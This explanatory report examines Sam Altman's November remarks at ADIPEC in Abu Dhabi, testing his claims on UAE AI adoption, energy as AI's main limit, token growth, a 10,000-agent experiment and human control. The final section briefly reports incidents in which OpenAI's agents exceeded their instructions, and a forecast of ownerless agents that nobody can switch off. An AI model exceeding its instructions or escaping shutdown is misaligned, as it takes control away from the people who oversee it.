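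OpenAI may disclose more when it lists its shares, but MGX's stake is probably too small for American rules to require it. A company going public must name every shareholder with more than 5 per cent and describe its significant dealings with them. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 per cent of OpenAI would cost $62.5 billion, more than MGX raised for its new fund. Mubadala's accounts may not reveal more either, because international accounting standards let state-controlled companies leave out many details of their dealings with one another.

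To show that the OpenAI agreement was an ordinary purchase, Mubadala could itself publish the price, the other suppliers it considered and whether Al Mubarak took part in the decision. It belongs to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, whose voluntary Santiago Principles call for members to disclose any aims other than financial return that influence their investments.

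## What Sam Altman said at ADIPEC

Sam Altman spoke at ADIPEC's opening ceremony on 2 November, after Sultan Al Jaber's keynote and the ADNOC signing. He gave a speech and then answered questions from Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (Gnana, 2026) credits a picture of the conversation to ADIPEC's YouTube channel, so the event evidently filmed it. No full transcript appears to be public, and press accounts differ on some of the wording.

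Altman was speaking as a supplier to his customers. ADNOC, which hosts ADIPEC (Waters, 2026, *ADIPEC 2026 opens in Abu Dhabi*), had just agreed to use OpenAI's technology. OpenAI was also still raising money from UAE investors. The National belongs to a media group owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who chairs Mubadala, another of OpenAI's customers that day. Altman had good reasons to praise the country and to be optimistic about what AI could do for an oil company, though that doesn't make his remarks untrue.

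Altman also praised Abu Dhabi and the UAE in his written statement for the signings, saying they were "setting a bold, global standard for AI integration" so that AI's benefits would reach everyone. He predicted that AI would "transform the economics of the energy world", Stanciuc reported.

### "The most forward-looking country"

Altman said on stage that he thought the UAE had "consistently been the most forward-looking country in the world for AI adoption", according to IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026). Of the two main Arabic accounts, WAM's applies "the most" to AI in general, while Al Bayan's calls the UAE "one of the most" forward-looking countries for AI adoption. Altman was speaking English, so the English version is probably the closest to what he said.

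Altman had praised the UAE before he had contracts there. In June 2023, four months before OpenAI's partnership with G42, he commended the country's "desire, commitment and willingness to participate" in AI, as The National (2023) reported. In February 2024, he suggested that it could become a place to test rules for AI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’* (2024). But he has praised other host countries too. In a speech in India, he argued that the country was well suited to build AI and shape its future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*.

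The best support for his remark is Microsoft's estimate that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the UAE use AI. Microsoft publishes such estimates for most countries, and at the end of 2025 it ranked the UAE first with 64 per cent, ahead of Singapore with 60.9 per cent. The United States was 24th with 28.3 per cent.

Microsoft uses anonymised records from its own products to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI service during the period. It adjusts the estimate for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts as much as an engineer who used agents all day. The figure does not measure whether people used AI at work, whether it helped them, or how far companies and government offices have adopted it.

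The adjustments matter a lot in the UAE because many residents are migrant workers who probably rely on phones, while Microsoft's best data covers Windows computers. Microsoft also owns shares in both OpenAI and G42, so it benefits from the UAE's reputation in AI, though that hardly explains why the United States, its home country, ranks so low.

In September 2025 Anthropic ranked countries by a different measure, their share of Claude use relative to their share of the world's working-age people. Israel came first and Singapore second, and the UAE was not in the top five. That ranking covers only one company's product and gives heavy users more weight than occasional ones. Altman's remark is therefore well supported if "adoption" means the share of people who have used AI, but much less so if it means how much they use it.

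### Is energy the biggest limit on AI?

Asked about the one challenge he faced, Altman answered "Energy". He said OpenAI could make its models more efficient and use robots to improve chip factories and assemble servers. These steps would cut most of the cost of AI, he said, but "atoms are still atoms", and power would still have to be physically supplied. He expected energy to be the main influence on what AI costs and how much of it people can have.

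For now, electricity is a small part of the cost. Stargate UAE would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if it ran continuously at its full capacity of one gigawatt. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $440 million a year, or $2.2 billion over five years. Reuters put the cost of building it at $30 billion. That figure would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before five years of electricity cost more than construction.

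Altman's answer makes more sense as a statement about availability. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were expected to spend 75 per cent more in 2026, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that IT Business Net cites. Companies with that much to spend can afford electricity, but they can't quickly get a new power station or a connection to the grid. The IEA agrees that this limits growth, but in November it also listed shortages of memory and chip-packaging capacity as limits, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

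Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. In April 2026 the IEA expected them to use about 950 TWh by 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's demand, and by November it had raised its projection to 1,000 TWh. The April projection implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, slightly slower than in 2025. All the figures include data centres that do ordinary work such as storing photographs and running websites, but AI accounts for about three quarters of the expected increase.

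### Less energy per request, far more requests

Altman also said that the energy needed for each request had fallen greatly while use had soared. According to WAM, he linked the two, saying that people use AI more as it becomes cheaper.

The published energy figures for a single request are small. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) says that Altman has put the average ChatGPT request at 0.34 watt-hours, Google has reported 0.24 for a typical text request to Gemini, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated about 0.3 for GPT-4o. Each figure describes a single point in time, so they don't show whether energy use per request has fallen. The 2025 paper in which Google published its figure gives better evidence of a fall, reporting a drop by a factor of 33 in a year. OpenAI has published no comparable series for ChatGPT.

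OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 30 July, by which time the company had reached a billion active users, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A lower price is only indirect evidence of lower energy use, since a company can also cut prices to win customers.

Ordinary chat accounts for little of the demand for electricity. If a billion people each made ten requests a day at 0.34 watt-hours per request, the requests would use about 1.2 TWh a year, roughly 0.25 per cent of what data centres used in 2025. Training, video and agents need far more energy than a short answer, and OpenAI has sold agents to ADNOC.

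### The heaviest user at OpenAI

Altman illustrated the growth in use with tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Six years ago, he said, the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100,000 tokens a month. The heaviest user now uses about 500 billion, Al Bayan reported:

500,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5,000,000

The earlier figure is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The new one is about 375 billion words a month, or 145,000 a second. The figure grew five-million-fold in six years, an average of about 13-fold a year.

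Much of the new total is probably text that agents read more than once. An agent normally rereads its instructions, files and earlier work at each step. If these came to 100,000 tokens and the task took 100 steps, the agent would process 10 million tokens even if it wrote only a few pages. The heaviest user's monthly total would cover 50,000 such tasks. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how much useful work people get from AI.

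Altman had made the same comparison in June, but with a top figure of 100 billion tokens a month, according to Sunil's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month* (2026). Higher figures were already public in June, according to ifeng's *奥尔特曼：OpenAI内部有人每月用掉约1000亿个词元* (2026). Peter Steinberger, a developer who joined OpenAI, had posted a screenshot showing 603 billion tokens in 30 days, and The New York Times had reported that one OpenAI employee used 210 billion in a week. The heaviest user's consumption may have grown fivefold in five months, but given these higher figures, Altman may instead have been counting different users on the two occasions.

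赵 reports in *AI成本从"无人在意"到"巨大问题"，Altman公开承认行业烧钱危机* that Steinberger's tokens cost about $1.3 million. At the same average price, 500 billion tokens a month would cost about $1.1 million. OpenAI's staff are unusual because their employer sells the tokens and has ranked employees by how many they use. Other companies were cutting back by June. Uber set limits after its engineers spent their entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

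In a less quoted part of his June remarks, Altman said that 100,000 tokens a month, once almost the highest use in the world, was now roughly the average per person worldwide. This is more relevant to energy than the better-known remarks because a change in average use affects the world's electricity demand far more than one extreme user does.

Efficiency gains have not kept up with the heaviest user's growth in token use. Even if energy use per token had fallen to a thousandth of its earlier level, that user's total energy use would have risen 5,000-fold.

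### Could AI add more energy than it uses?

Altman said AI companies had spent years telling the energy industry what they needed, and it was time for them to help the industry in return. He wanted AI to add more to the world's energy supply than data centres consume. He suggested it could do this by inventing materials, improving turbine designs and solving engineering problems. One reason for his enthusiasm about ADNOC, he said, was that models had become capable of making a real difference only in the past few months.

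The IEA has estimated that existing uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (roughly 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy that the world's homes, businesses and vehicles use. On these figures, achieving just over a quarter of that saving would offset the electricity that data centres are expected to need in 2030.

That calculation favours AI in several ways. The saving could happen if companies adopted the technology widely, while the growth in data centres is already under way. The two figures are for different years, and data centres will probably need more power by 2035. The saving includes fuel as well as electricity, and a power station may burn two units of gas to produce one of electricity. Saved energy is not new supply, and people may spend the money they save on using more energy.

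Researchers have measured gains, but on a much smaller scale. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues let an AI system run the cooling equipment at two commercial sites, where it cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent. That system was not a language model. Altman gave no example of a turbine, material or oil field that already produces more energy because of the newer models he had in mind.

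For ADNOC, a net increase could mean more oil. If efficient gas plants powered the whole of Stargate UAE, they would burn about 16 TWh of gas a year, equal to the energy in 26,000 barrels of oil a day. That is about 0.6 per cent of the UAE's output, so OpenAI's agents could plausibly help ADNOC find that much. Matching the world's data centres in 2030 on the same basis would take about 2.8 million barrels a day, more than half of ADNOC's production capacity. Altman's aim concerns only the quantity of energy, so oil would meet it as well as the same amount of energy from a wind farm, although burning the oil adds to emissions.

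### 10,000 agents for four days

As an example of what AI can now do, Altman described an experiment in which 10,000 agents worked together for four days with no hierarchy or central management. According to Al Bayan, the agents explored different approaches, shared their findings, learned from one another and chose their own tasks.

He was probably describing OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In September OpenAI announced that an internal system of about 10,000 agents had solved it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026). The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down.

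Engineers who design turbines and pipelines already calculate approximate answers to these equations without having settled that question. The solution is evidence of how well the agents can reason, but it will not by itself make a turbine more efficient.

The experiment amounts to 40,000 days of agents' work, or about 110 years. Mathematics suits this approach because agents can pursue thousands of ideas and discard those that fail, and a proof can be checked line by line. A plan for an oil field can't be checked this way, because it can fit all the available data and still be wrong about the rock.

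Supervising so many agents would also be hard. A person who spent one minute on each agent's work would need 167 hours, about four working weeks, to get through them all once. The experiment lasted four days. ADNOC has not said how many agents it plans to run.

### "No room for debate" on human control

Altman told Al-Oraibi that people must keep control of AI's future as it becomes more capable, and that there was "no room for debate" about this. He said AI should remain a tool that serves people, and that people should not hand decisions over to it. According to Al Bayan, he added that AI companies had to prove they could prevent serious accidents and keep their systems' behaviour in line with human values.

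Altman had made the same argument more specifically during the previous two months. In September he told Axios (2026) that he expected AI's progress to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. He then addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting also covered in *ChatGPT and Anthropic chiefs tell UN that humans must be centre of* (Combs, 2026). He said there that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case that people would stay in control of it, according to *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (EconoTimes, 2026).

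In a post on X around the time of ADIPEC, Altman wrote that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) paired this post with a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had kept releasing more advanced models after calling for a slower pace. OpenAI's releases are consistent with Altman's principle if it had a strong case that each model was safe. But OpenAI had also disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence of safety.

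Few people would openly argue that humans should lose control of AI. The disagreement is over how to keep control and whether that is possible. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has forecast agents that no human owns, running on copies of models that nobody can switch off. His forecast doesn't mean he endorses that outcome, but it suggests he considers likely what Altman ruled out.

The principle also leaves open which people should be in control. Human control includes an official overruling a mistaken assessment of a food shipment, and it also includes a security agency directing a model to search for critics of the government. At the Security Council, Altman warned against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a few companies or countries. In Abu Dhabi, ADNOC's managers, Mubadala's staff and government officials will control OpenAI's systems, and all of them answer to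 the same ruling family.
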